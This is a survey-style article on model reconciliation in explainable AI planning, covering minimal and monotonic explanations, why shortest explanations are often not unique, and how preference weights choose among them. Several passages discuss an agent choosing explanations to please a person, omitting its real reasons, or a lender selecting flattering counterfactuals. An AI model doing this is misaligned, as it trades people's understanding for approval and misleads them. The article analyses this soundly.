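# Choosing among equally good AI explanations: non-uniqueness, human preferences and validity

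## Explanation as correcting a person's model of a task

Model reconciliation is a way for an AI agent, usually a robot or a planning program, to explain a decision to a person. The agent compares its own model of the task with its estimate of the person's model. It then tells the person about enough of the differences that its decision is the best one under the person's updated model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

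An agent often has several sets of corrections that are equally short and equally sufficient, but people prefer some to others. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) compared kinds of correction that planning researchers had treated as equivalent and found that people preferred those about the effects of actions. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati took up the ethical question this raises, asking whether an agent may use what it knows of people's preferences to give them the explanation they would like best, at the cost of "departing from a more valid explanation". They found it unclear what the agent should do. A 2020 survey of the field, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, still listed the choice among competing explanations as a subject for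 further research.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati also did not say what makes one explanation more valid than another. "More valid" can mean at least four things, and distinguishing them requires a few concepts from planning.

### Two models of one task

A planning task consists of the facts that hold at the start, the facts that should hold at the end (the goal), and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it; effects, which are facts it makes true or false; and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. By convention, a sequence has infinite cost if it misses the goal or includes an action whose preconditions don't hold when its turn comes. An optimal plan is one with the lowest cost.

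Model reconciliation needs two descriptions of the same task. The agent's model is what the agent believes about the starting facts, the goal and the actions. The person's model is the agent's estimate of what the person believes about them. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) remark in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that people do not have planning code in their heads.

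The person's model and the agent's model can each be written as a list of facts. Each fact specifies one condition that is part of the start or the goal, one condition that an action requires, makes true or makes false, or the cost of an action. A model difference is a fact that appears on only one of the two lists. An explanation is a set of edits to the person's list, each of which adds a fact from the agent's list or removes one that is not on it.

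An agent needs to explain its plan when the plan is optimal in the agent's model but another plan looks better in the person's model. That other plan, which the person expected or has in mind, is called the foil. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish two questions the person might ask. If the person asks "why not that plan?", the agent only has to correct the person's model enough to make its own plan better than the named foil. If the person asks "why this plan?", the foil could be any plan the person can think of, and the corrections have to address all of them at once. Most of the work on model reconciliation described here addresses the second question.

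An agent could also avoid explaining by doing what the person expects. This is not always possible, and it is impossible in the standard example.

### The Fetch robot

Fetch is a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. It has to tuck the arm and crouch before it drives anywhere, or it may topple. Chakraborti and colleagues give it the job of carrying a block from one place to another, under the eye of a person who lacks three facts about it:

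- moving requires a tucked arm;
- moving requires a crouch;
- tucking the arm also puts the robot into the crouch.

The person expects the robot to pick up the block, move, and put it down. The robot's plan adds a tuck before the move, which seems unnecessary to the person. Tucking also makes the robot crouch, so the plan doesn't need a separate crouch action.

Suppose the robot answers with a single correction, that moving requires a tucked arm. When the person works the task out again, they see that the robot must tuck its arm after the pick-up before it can drive off. Their optimal plan now has the same four actions as the robot's, so the robot's plan no longer surprises them. They still know nothing about crouching, but that doesn't matter for this plan.

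Then the person learns, say from the manual, that moving also requires a crouch. This true fact ruins the explanation because the person still believes that tucking affects only the arm. They now think the robot must take five actions (pick up, tuck, crouch, move and put down), so its four-action plan, which the explanation had made look sensible, looks impossible.

Chakraborti and colleagues offer a more robust explanation with two corrections: the robot must be crouched to move, and tucking makes it crouch. Once these corrections are made, no further fact about the robot can invalidate the plan.

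Three differences allow eight selections, few enough to check by hand. The table does so, with every action costing the same.

| What the robot tells the person | Cheapest plan in the person's corrected model | The robot's plan in that model | Does it hold up if the person learns more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pick up, move, put down | one action too long | – |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal | no |
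| Moving requires a crouch | pick up, crouch, move, put down | impossible | – |
| Tucking also crouches | pick up, move, put down | one action too long | – |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; moving requires a crouch | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | impossible | – |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking also crouches | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal | yes |
| Moving requires a crouch; tucking also crouches | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | optimal, in a tie | yes |
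| All three facts | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal | yes |

### Complete, minimal and monotonic explanations

A complete explanation is a set of corrections after which no foil is better than the agent's decision in the person's model. Let π be the agent's plan and M̂ the person's corrected model. The explanation is complete when C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂), meaning that the plan's cost in the corrected model equals the lowest cost of any plan there. Four of the eight selections in the table meet this condition.

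A plan that ties for the lowest cost also passes, so a person who has heard the two facts about crouching can still ask why the robot doesn't just crouch and go. In their model, that foil has the same cost as the robot's plan, and the robot could rule it out only with the fact it left out, that moving requires a tucked arm. The two facts therefore answer "why this plan?" under the definition but would fail the stricter test that Sreedharan and colleagues set for a named foil, where the agent's plan must have a strictly lower cost.

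A minimal explanation, known in the literature as a "minimally complete explanation" (MCE), is a complete explanation with the fewest corrections. For Fetch, it is the single correction about the tucked arm. Neither of the other two facts is a complete explanation by itself.

A monotonic explanation is a complete explanation that stays complete whatever further true differences the person learns. The shortest is called a "minimally monotonic explanation" (MME). For Fetch, an MME has two corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues give the pair about crouching, but pairing the correction about the tucked arm with the one about the side effect of tucking also meets their definitions. Even this toy task therefore has a tie for the shortest monotonic explanation.

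The extra notion is needed because telling a person more true facts does not always make an explanation more complete. One true fact explains Fetch's plan, a particular pair of facts leaves it unexplained, and all three facts together explain it.

Telling the person every difference between the two models is always complete and monotonic, since the person ends up with the agent's own model, and it requires hardly any search, but the explanation can be long. To measure how much shorter it could be, Chakraborti and colleagues took three standard planning domains and deleted preconditions and effects at random to produce a person's model. With ten deletions in a domain about a planetary rover, the minimal explanation needed one or two corrections. With ten in a domain about stacking blocks, it needed two or three, and the monotonic one needed three to five. In a logistics domain with five deletions,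 both kinds needed four or five, so they were little or no shorter than the full list. These gaps in knowledge were simulated, and how much shorter an explanation could be for a real person depends on where their misunderstandings lie. Finding the short explanation also takes a lot of computation, because the agent may have to try a large share of the possible selections of differences. Ten differences allow 1,024 selections, and the search for a minimal explanation at that size took between 48 seconds and almost two hours on four block-stacking problems.

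It is also not obvious that people want brevity for its own sake. Sreedharan and colleagues asked students to explain a robot's route to a teammate who had a faulty map, by marking corrections on the teammate's copy. Twelve students got no further instruction, and most of their explanations marked every difference. The researchers told another ten to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal. The researchers suggest that the first group may have been so thorough because the maps had few differences and nobody was short of time. With only 22 participants, the study is modest evidence that people explain minimally when they need to limit communication but don't seem to do so by default.

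### What "more valid" can mean

The phrase covers four separate properties. An explanation is true by the agent's own model if every correction in it agrees with that model. It is complete if, once the person accepts it, no foil beats the agent's decision. It is stable if no further true fact can undo that result. It is faithful if it reports what the agent relied on to reach the decision.

Explanations of this kind are true relative to the agent's model, which can itself be wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that cannot open a drawer because its model wrongly represents the drawer as already open, while the user can see that it is shut. An explanation that cites the open drawer would match the robot's model but be false. The 2017 method guarantees only that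 explanations are true to the agent's model, because every edit must bring the person's model closer to it. If a designer lifts that requirement, the agent can also deny facts or make them up.

The definitions do not require an explanation to be faithful. Completeness concerns whether the decision is justified in the person's model, so an agent could reach a decision in one way, justify it in another, and still give a complete explanation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati concede that a short explanation omits "a lot of details of the agent model that were actually used". In the Fetch example, the robot tucks its arm because moving requires a tucked arm and because tucking makes a separate crouch unnecessary. The single correction gives only the first reason. The published monotonic explanation is more stable but arguably no more faithful, because it gives only the second reason and omits the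 plainer one. Giving all three facts would cover everything in the model that bears on the plan, but it would not reveal how the planner searched for it.

"Departing from a more valid explanation" could therefore mean telling the person something false, or something true that doesn't settle their question, settles it only until they learn more, or was never the agent's reason. A single answer is unlikely to cover all four cases.

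### What the method assumes

All of this assumes that the agent knows the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues state this assumption so that they can concentrate on generating explanations, and say that in practice a robot would have to learn the model. The table shows how an explanation can fail if the robot's estimate of the model is wrong. If the person already knows that moving requires a crouch and the estimate misses this, the robot will offer only its correction about the tucked arm, which is a complete explanation only under that estimate. The four-action plan looked impossible to this person before the correction because nothing in it seemed to make the robot crouch. It still looks impossible afterwards because they now know both requirements but not the side effect that makes the robot crouch.

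Later work loosens the assumption that the agent knows the person's model. Sreedharan and colleagues let the agent mark some facts as uncertain. With k such facts, there are 2^k models the person might hold, and the agent either looks for one explanation that works in all of them or asks the person questions to narrow them down. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) uses no explicit model of the person. Besch and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for assistive robots, since users would find it cumbersome to supply their entire mental model. Their system starts from the user's question. When someone asks why the robot can't grasp a greenish cup, a language model matches the words against the robot's records and infers what the person must believe. The user can also correct the robot, which the 2017 paper only mentions as a possibility.

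The method also assumes that the person reasons as well as the agent does. Once told that moving requires a tucked arm, the person must work out the new optimal plan, which is easy with four actions and much harder with forty. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) grant that people are not perfectly rational in this way, but reply that studies have still found the explanations useful. One can relax the requirement by letting the person accept any plan within some margin of the optimal one.

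The studies partly support both the worry and the reply. Sreedharan and colleagues had 27 people judge whether a robot's routes were optimal, and let them ask for an explanation in exchange for a small deduction of points. Those who asked mostly reached the right verdict. But people did not ask around 40% of the time when the route was worse than the best one on their own map, and they asked about a third of the time when it was already the best. The researchers attributed the missing requests mainly to the limits of human inference, and the needless ones partly to a scoring system that rewarded caution.

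For some tasks, the agent cannot meet the standard either. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with systems that mix discrete choices with continuous change. Optimal planning for these systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can find an optimal plan in every case. The paper questions whether an explanation needs one.

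## Why the shortest explanation is often not unique

Fetch has only one minimal explanation, but its task is tiny. A robot that explains its route through a building can easily have several minimal explanations.

### Three routes, six explanations

Suppose a robot takes the long way round a building. The person's map shows three shorter routes to the same goal but leaves out six blockages: two on the north route (n1 and n2), three on the middle route (m1, m2 and m3) and one on the south route (s1). The map is otherwise correct.

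The person will accept the robot's route once every shorter one is closed on their map, and one blockage is enough to close a route. A complete explanation therefore names at least one blockage on each shorter route. The north route has two blockages, the middle has three and the south has one, so the robot can do this in 3, 7 and 1 ways respectively. That makes 3 × 7 × 1 = 21 complete explanations among the 64 possible selections. Of these, 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 are minimal, because they name only one blockage per route, or three facts in all.

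All six explanations are true in the robot's model. They are stable, because any fact the person has yet to learn is another blockage, which can only make the shorter routes look worse. They are also about equally faithful, since each omits three blockages that the robot's planner may have considered. But the person may care which one they get. If n1 is a wet floor and n2 is a new wall, only an explanation that includes n2 gives them a reason to avoid the north route tomorrow.

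If there is also a locked door, d, on a stretch that the north and middle routes share, it closes both routes, so {d, s1} is a complete explanation and the only one with just two facts. The other six are no longer the shortest, but every fact in them is still needed. For example, if the robot drops any fact from {n1, m1, s1}, one of the shorter routes opens again.

"Shortest" can therefore mean having the fewest facts or having no superfluous fact, and the literature uses "minimal" for both. Here, "minimal" means having the fewest facts. An explanation is irredundant if it is complete and no smaller selection of its facts is complete. Every minimal explanation is irredundant, but an irredundant explanation may not be minimal. In Fetch, the two facts about crouching are irredundant because neither works without the other, but they are not minimal because the single correction about the tucked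 arm is shorter.

The distinction matters because irredundant explanations are easier to find than shortest ones. On the map, the robot can start with all seven blockages and remove them one at a time as long as the explanation stays complete. If it removes the door first, it ends up with three facts and misses the two-fact explanation.

### Hitting sets

A hitting set contains at least one item from each of several lists. On the map, each shorter route has a list of the blockages on it, and a set of blockages is a complete explanation exactly when it is a hitting set of those lists. If no blockage lies on two routes, the number of minimal explanations is the product of the lengths of the lists. Ten blockages can then give at most 36 minimal explanations, for instance when the lists contain three, three and four blockages.

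Routes that share blockages can allow many more irredundant explanations. Their number is limited because none can contain another (the larger one would have a superfluous fact). In 1928 the mathematician Emanuel Sperner proved that if sets are drawn from the same n items and none contains another, there can be at most "n choose n/2" of them, with n/2 rounded down if n is odd. For ten differences, the limit is 252.

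A contrived map reaches the limit. It has 210 shorter routes, one for each way of choosing six of the ten blockages, and each route contains its chosen six. Any five blockages close every route, because each route contains six and only five others remain. Any four blockages leave open the route that contains the other six. All 252 selections of five facts are therefore minimal explanations. No real building looks like this, but the example shows that insisting on the fewest facts doesn't by itself keep the number of candidates down.

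Sperner's limit applies to model differences of any kind, but the picture of lists works only for blockages. Adding an item to a hitting set always gives another hitting set, so the picture is accurate only if adding true facts to an explanation never makes it stop working. This may not hold if the person can also learn that a passage is open.

In a second building, every route shorter than the robot's detour runs through a lobby. The corridor into the lobby is blocked (a), and so are both exits from the lobby towards the goal (b and c). An open side passage also leads into the lobby (p), but the person's map shows it as a wall. The robot can explain its detour by mentioning only a, since the person then sees no way into the lobby. If the person later learns p, they see a way in and two ways out, so the explanation fails. It works again once b and c are added. No collection of lists can produce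 this pattern, in which an explanation works, fails and then works again as facts are added.

The map analogy fails in Fetch for a different reason. Learning that the robot must crouch to move reveals no new plans, but it can make the robot's own plan look impossible. This can't happen on a map, because a true blockage never lies on the robot's route.

### Ties among monotonic explanations

The lists apply again to monotonic explanations, because by definition these stay valid when further true facts are added. In Fetch, one list contains only the fact that tucking makes the robot crouch, and the other contains the two preconditions of moving, a tucked arm and a crouch. A monotonic explanation must include at least one fact from each list, so two explanations tie for the shortest, each combining the side effect of tucking with one of the preconditions.

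Chakraborti and colleagues state more generally, in Proposition 4 of the 2017 paper, that a task can have several shortest monotonic explanations. They trace this to causal links, where one action brings about something that a later action needs. Several model differences may support the same link, and the robot needs to reveal only one of them. In Fetch, either precondition is enough to show the person why the tuck comes before the move. The proposition covers only monotonic explanations, but Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) say in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that minimal explanations may not be unique either.

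By Proposition 5, a minimal explanation is never longer than a shortest monotonic one, but it need not be part of it. The first claim follows from the definitions, since every monotonic explanation is also complete. Fetch is again an example of the second, because the correction about the tucked arm belongs to one of the two shortest monotonic explanations but not to the other, the pair of corrections about crouching.

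According to the 2017 paper, this mismatch arises because there can be several shortest monotonic explanations. That can't be the whole reason, because the lobby has only one, {b, c}, and it doesn't contain the minimal explanation {a}. Closing both exits works however many ways into the lobby the person discovers, and no other pair of facts does that. So a robot that starts with the minimal explanation and later adds to it to make it stable may give more facts than necessary. In the lobby, it would have given a, b and c, when b and c would have been enough.

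### How a program picks one

The search algorithm from 2017 works outwards from the person's model. It keeps a queue of partly corrected models and repeats three steps:

1. It takes a model with the fewest edits from the queue.
2. It computes the cheapest plan in that model. If the robot's plan costs no more, it stops and returns the edits as the explanation.
3. Otherwise it creates every model that is one edit closer to the robot's, and adds those it has not yet examined to the queue.

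The algorithm takes models with fewer edits from the queue first, so the first complete explanation it finds is a minimal one. But several models in the queue usually have the same number of edits. The algorithm then prioritizes edits that concern an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would expect. If candidates are still tied, it picks one uniformly at random.

On Fetch, the draw affects only how soon the search ends, because a single one-fact explanation is complete. On the map with three routes, it affects which explanation the person hears, so two people with the same map and the same question could get different explanations for reasons unrelated to either of them. Chakraborti and colleagues chose to treat all corrections as equally important. They note that the agent could instead weight the corrections differently without changing the algorithm.

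The search for a monotonic explanation instead starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences that can safely go unmentioned. If it finds a second set of the same size, it keeps the first, so the explanation it returns can depend on the order of the search. Once leaving out some differences has spoiled the explanation, the search can skip every larger set that contains them. On four block-stacking problems with ten differences, it examined between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 possible models.

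Both searches were slow on the hardware of the time. The table gives the ranges that Chakraborti and colleagues measured over four problems in each domain.

| Domain | Model differences | Facts in a minimal explanation | Search time (seconds) | Facts in a monotonic explanation | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 10 | 2–3 | 12–127 | 3–5 | 305–1,101 |
| Planetary rover | 10 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 1–2 | 2,018–3,801 |
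| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 4–5 | 9–14 |

A separate test on block stacking increased the number of differences. On one problem, the search for a minimal explanation took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 seconds with five, 600 seconds with seven and almost two hours with ten.

These experiments recorded size and time but not the number of ties, so they don't show how often the random draw mattered. It can't have mattered in two of the logistics problems, because the explanation needed all five differences. Where three facts out of ten were enough, as many as 120 selections of that size might have been complete. To choose among the tied explanations, an agent would have to keep searching after finding the first.

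Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, used the lists to build a faster search. They represent each model as a set of logical statements. Some conclusion follows from the agent's statements but not from the person's, and an explanation is the smallest set of the agent's statements that, added to the person's, makes the conclusion follow. Each list is called a correction set, which is a smallest group of the agent's statements without which the conclusion would not follow, even if the person accepted all the others. A correction set corresponds to a shorter route together with all its blockages.

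The program starts without the lists and collects them as it runs. It finds a smallest hitting set of the lists it has so far and checks whether the conclusion follows from that set. If not, it computes a list that the set missed and tries again.

Their worked example uses abstract letters, but it is easier to follow with everyday content. The agent wants to convince someone that a parcel went up by the ramp. It knows that the parcel took either the ramp or the lift. It also knows that the lift log records every parcel but is empty, and that the lift camera films every parcel but filmed nothing. The person already knows that the log is empty. The program's first list contains the two statements about how the log and the camera work. It tries the one about the log, but this isn't enough, because the person doesn't know that the parcel took either the ramp or the lift. That statement forms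 the second list, and adding it completes the explanation.

The resulting explanation has two statements, and no other explanation here is as short. The agent could also argue from the camera, but because the person doesn't know what the camera filmed, that explanation would need three statements, none of them superfluous.

Hitting sets work here because a logical conclusion still follows when more statements are added. To accept a plan as optimal, however, the person must also believe that it can be carried out, and adding statements can make a feasible plan look impossible, as in Fetch. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore have the program make the plan feasible first, then look for the smallest explanation of why no shorter plan exists. If the two sets of statements contradict each other, the program begins by deleting a smallest conflicting group from the person's set, and these deletions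 don't count towards the length of the explanation.

Vasileiou and colleagues compared their program with the 2017 algorithm on twelve planning problems. When the person's model lacked every precondition, the older algorithm took between 130 and 356 seconds. The new program took less than six seconds on ten of the problems, and 108 and 145 seconds on the other two. On one block-stacking problem with fewer differences between the models, however, the new program took 125 seconds and the older one 9.5. When several hitting sets tie for smallest, the program returns whichever one its solver finds. Vasileiou and colleagues leave other ways of choosing, such as weights on the statements, to future work.

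### The same ties in classifiers

Classifiers are programs that sort cases into classes, such as loan applications into accepted and rejected. Researchers have counted explanations much more thoroughly for classifiers than for planners. A sufficient reason for a classifier's decision, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee.

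Suppose a lender's program accepts anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a permanent job, savings and a guarantor. An applicant who meets all three gets the loan. The job and the savings are a sufficient reason, because with those two the guarantor makes no difference. The job and the guarantor are also sufficient, as are the savings and the guarantor. Each of these reasons has two features, so we can't choose between them by length.

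The number of sufficient reasons can grow very fast as features are added. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found an image of a handwritten digit for which a decision tree had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of them very different from one another. Considering only the shortest ones does not always help. Audemard and colleagues prove that for any odd number of features n, there is a tree with 2n + 1 nodes and a case for which 2^√(n−1) sufficient reasons tie for the shortest. With 101 features, a tree of 203 nodes can have 1,024 shortest sufficient reasons for a single case.

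*ExplAIner* (2026) constructs decision trees in which a case has exactly two sufficient reasons, which are equally long and share no features. *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing* (2026) finds that explanations can also be non-unique in logical abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. Neither removing superfluous elements nor preferring fewer elements guarantees a single set of explanations.

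Preferring short reasons is still useful because people can inspect them more easily. Fernandes and Rocha (2026) point out in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* that a case can have sufficient reasons of different lengths. Their method finds a shortest one for linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. But several reasons may share that shortest length.

A program can report the share of reasons that include each feature, instead of picking one reason. Audemard and colleagues call this share the feature's explanatory importance, and *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) recommends such a count as an unbiased measure of a feature's influence. In the loan example, each condition appears in two of the three reasons, which seems fair.

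The result is odder for the map with the locked door, which has seven irredundant explanations. The south blockage appears in all seven, each north blockage in three, each middle blockage in two, and the door in only one. By this measure the door is the least important fact on the map, although it belongs to the single shortest explanation. Counting this way gives long and short explanations equal weight, which is also a choice.

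Counterfactual explanations have the form "you would have been accepted if...". Suppose an applicant to the same lender has a permanent job but no savings or guarantor, and the program rejects them. One explanation is that they would have been accepted with savings. Another is that they would have been accepted with a guarantor. Both are true, and each requires changing only one feature.

The rejection has only one sufficient reason: the applicant has neither savings nor a guarantor. A contrastive explanation is an irredundant set of features whose change can flip the decision. Every sufficient reason is an irredundant hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and every contrastive explanation is an irredundant hitting set of the sufficient reasons. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) used this relation to list every explanation of both kinds for every case in six datasets.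 There were typically fewer sufficient reasons than contrastive explanations, as there are for the rejected applicant.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, work through a three-feature example with the same structure and then measure how common such ties are. They trained classifiers built from many small decision trees on 21 public datasets. For each of 3,755 predictions, they tried to list all the closest cases with a different outcome, meaning those that change the fewest features. The 3,327 lists they completed contained between 1 and 17,697 cases, with a median of 19. The other 428 searches ran out of time after five minutes. The researchers attribute the long searches to the number of closest cases, so these figures probably understate how many there are. The counts also include different new values of the same feature separately,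 so 19 closest cases need not mean 19 different things for an applicant to change.

One response to such ties is to report all of the closest cases, joined by "or". The rejected applicant would get a short and complete explanation, that they needed savings or a guarantor, but nobody could use a list of 17,697 cases. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a shorter form, which gives one set of features to change, their new values, and the features that must stay the same for the change to work. The median number of features to change was one. The set of features that must stay the same is not unique either, and which set the program finds depends on the order in which it checks them.

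A finer measure of distance can also break ties. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a program that suggests outings. On a hot day, it suggests the beach to a friend who likes climbing. It would have suggested the mountains if the day had been mild, and the cinema if it had been freezing. Both counterfactuals change one feature, so they tie on the number of features changed. If mild counts as closer to hot than freezing does, only the mild-day counterfactual remains.

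They also prove a more general result about methods that always return at least one counterfactual, use only values that the case doesn't already have, and return only changes that flip the decision. Every such method is equivalent to ranking all the candidates and returning those at the top. Even a search for the closest case is therefore not neutral, because its measure of distance is a ranking that somebody had to choose.

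That choice matters little for outings. It is harder to defend for loans, because there is no obvious way to decide how much extra income is as big a change as adding a guarantor. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) says that the similarity measures used to define "smallest" changes are often contentious, and that people who want to challenge a decision often need to see several counterfactuals. An applicant who hears only that more savings would have helped can't tell whether the program would also have accepted them at a different address. The number of counterfactuals needed grows exponentially with the number of features that might be improper grounds for a decision, so in practice the applicant will see only a few. If the lender picks them, it can leave out the ones that reflect badly on it.

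## How an agent weighs model differences by their importance to a person

The search algorithm from 2017 counts every correction as one, so it has to pick among tied explanations at random. An agent can instead give each model difference an importance weight that reflects how burdensome or welcome it is to tell this particular person about it. Facts the person would rather hear get lower weights. The agent then prefers the complete explanation with the lowest total weight, Σ w(f), where w(f) is the weight of each fact f in the explanation. A minimal explanation is the special case in which every weight is 1.

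Chakraborti and colleagues noted that the search stays the same, except that the agent takes from the queue the partly corrected model with the lowest total weight instead of the one with the fewest edits. The first complete explanation it finds then has the lowest total weight. This works only if no weight is negative. Otherwise, adding another fact could give a heavy set of corrections a low total weight, but the search might stop before the agent adds that fact. For a monotonic explanation, the agent would look for the heaviest set of differences that it can leave out, instead of the largest.

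### Weights on the three-route map

Suppose that, in the building with three shorter routes and the locked door, this person's weights are 1 for n1, 3 for n2, 2 for m1, 1 for m2, 4 for m3, 2 for s1 and 5 for the door, d. The table lists the seven irredundant explanations. Every other complete explanation adds at least one unnecessary fact to one of these, so it has a higher total weight.

| Explanation | Number of facts | Total weight |
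|---|---|---|
| n1, m2, s1 | 3 | 4 |
| n1, m1, s1 | 3 | 5 |
| n2, m2, s1 | 3 | 6 |
| d, s1 | 2 | 7 |
| n1, m3, s1 | 3 | 7 |
| n2, m1, s1 | 3 | 7 |
| n2, m3, s1 | 3 | 9 |

The preferred explanation has three facts and a total weight of 4, while the shortest has two facts and a total weight of 7. Weighting therefore does more than break ties among the shortest explanations. The two-fact explanation uses the door in place of n1 and m2, which together weigh 2, so it would win only if the door weighed less than 2. A designer who wants weights only to break ties can have the agent compare lengths first, and then this person would hear about the door.

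Weights can also create new ties, as with the three explanations whose total weight is 7. If a person welcomes a fact so much that its weight is negative, the agent will add that fact to any explanation that would still be complete with it, whether or not the fact helps answer the question.

### What a sum cannot express

Summing weights assumes that the value of each fact doesn't depend on which other facts the person hears, which is often wrong. Suppose n1 and m1 are wet floors from the same burst pipe, and n2 and m2 are new walls from the same building work. Someone who likes a single story would rather hear n1 with m1 than with m2, but n2 with m2 than with m1. No set of weights can satisfy both preferences, because the first requires m1 to weigh less than m2 and the second requires the opposite.

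The same problem arises with facts that are useful only together. In Fetch, the crouch requirement is useful only alongside the side effect of tucking, and a low weight on the requirement can't represent that. The completeness test stops the agent from giving the requirement alone, but it doesn't affect how the agent ranks the explanations that pass.

An agent could also assign weights to pairs of differences. For ten differences, this adds 45 weights to the original ten, while scoring every possible selection separately would take 1,024 scores. Another option is to compute a single score for the whole explanation. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) uses a measure called explanatory power and defines the most preferred explanation as the one with the highest score.

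### What a weight stands for

A weight might measure how much effort a fact takes to understand, how relevant it is to the person's decisions, how plausible they would find it, or how much they would like to hear it. These measures can favor different facts even on the north route, where the robot has to mention either the wet floor or the new wall. The wall is more relevant to someone planning tomorrow's route. The wet floor is probably easier to believe, since new walls rarely appear overnight, and easier to understand, since the person doesn't have to update their mental map. What the person would like to hear may have nothing to do with the task. For example, someone who opposed building the wall might prefer to hear about the floor.

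All of these weights lead to a true and complete explanation, because the agent uses them only to rank explanations that are already true and complete. But they need different justifications. An agent that minimises effort does what a good teacher does, and one that maximises relevance serves the person's own aims. Favouring plausible facts is harder to justify, because the facts someone finds hardest to believe may be the ones they are most mistaken about, and the agent may then leave their worst errors in place. An agent that goes by what the person likes seeks their approval, which can come at the expense of their understanding.

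The answer to Chakraborti and Kambhampati's question about exploiting preferences therefore depends on what the preferences are about. A choice between two explanations doesn't reveal this. Someone who picks the wet-floor explanation may find it simpler, more believable or more pleasant to hear, and a weight inferred from that choice won't separate these reasons.

### What people prefer to hear and to tell

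In the study that prompted the question, Zahedi and colleagues compared corrections about the current state, the agent's goals and its capabilities, but did not establish why people preferred corrections about the effects of actions. The abstract of their two-page report gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the preference, so it supports at most a rough ranking of the kinds of correction.

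Even a reliable preference of this sort would often leave the choice open. Suppose Fetch gives every effect a weight e and every precondition a larger weight p, both above zero, and picks the explanation with the lowest total weight. The single correction about the tucked arm has weight p. Each alternative includes the side effect of tucking and at least one precondition, so its weight is at least p + e. The person therefore never hears about the effect, although they prefer effects. The two shortest monotonic explanations also remain tied, since each consists of one precondition and one effect. On the three-route map, every difference is a fact about the starting situation, so a preference for effects does not affect the choice.

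Chakraborti and colleagues' study, in which students corrected a teammate's faulty map, shows what people choose to tell others. Each student was given twelve routes to explain. The researchers sorted the explanations into those that gave every difference, those that gave the differences related to the plan's actions, minimal ones, and others. These categories show how much the students mentioned, but not which facts they chose when several minimal explanations were possible. All the differences concerned the location of rubble, so the study doesn't test the finding about effects.

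The explanations that fitted none of the types are more informative about weights. Some left out what the teammate could infer from watching the robot. For example, if the robot has already driven through a corridor marked as blocked, the rubble must be gone. The weight a fact deserves can therefore change once the robot moves. Some students argued against routes they expected the teammate to have in mind. Others compared the costs of the routes, which weights on model differences can't capture because such comparisons don't correct the teammate's model. The students were also more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added comments in their own words.

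Research on how people explain things to one another supports selecting among explanations, but not any particular set of weights. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues draws on Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller describes human explanations as contrastive, because they distinguish what happened from an alternative; social, because they take account of what the listener expects; and selective, because people choose among competing explanations. Model reconciliation captures the first two properties through the foil and the person's model. It originally implemented the third by minimising the number of corrections, but people don't necessarily choose the shortest explanation.

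Some evidence suggests that people often want more detail. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), participants preferred an explanation that listed every state and action 57.7% of the time, and one restricted to critical steps 26.3% of the time. This is consistent with how the students marked every difference when nobody asked them to be brief. Giving every fact a positive weight may be wrong for such people, because it treats each additional fact as a burden.

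Preferences also depend on the situation. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) asked people to rank explanations of a smart environment's behaviour in six interactive scenes. They strongly preferred counterfactual explanations when they felt a great need for an explanation and wanted to change the situation. People who generally liked longer explanations with reasons favoured causal ones. A weight that fits someone in one scene may therefore not fit them in another.

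It may also be hard to guess a person's weights from their demographics. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) found that people preferred some types of content to others on average, but several clustering methods showed no significant link between demographics and the types people preferred. If so, the agent has to learn the weights from the person or find a substitute.

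### Asking the person

The simplest method is to ask people what matters to them. Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020), in *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, had people choose from menus what a robot's route should optimise, which part of the route to explain, how much detail to give and what vocabulary to use. They analysed answers from 88 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw nine examples from three maps, and could change their choices between maps. Each example showed an explanation built from those choices next to a basic one.

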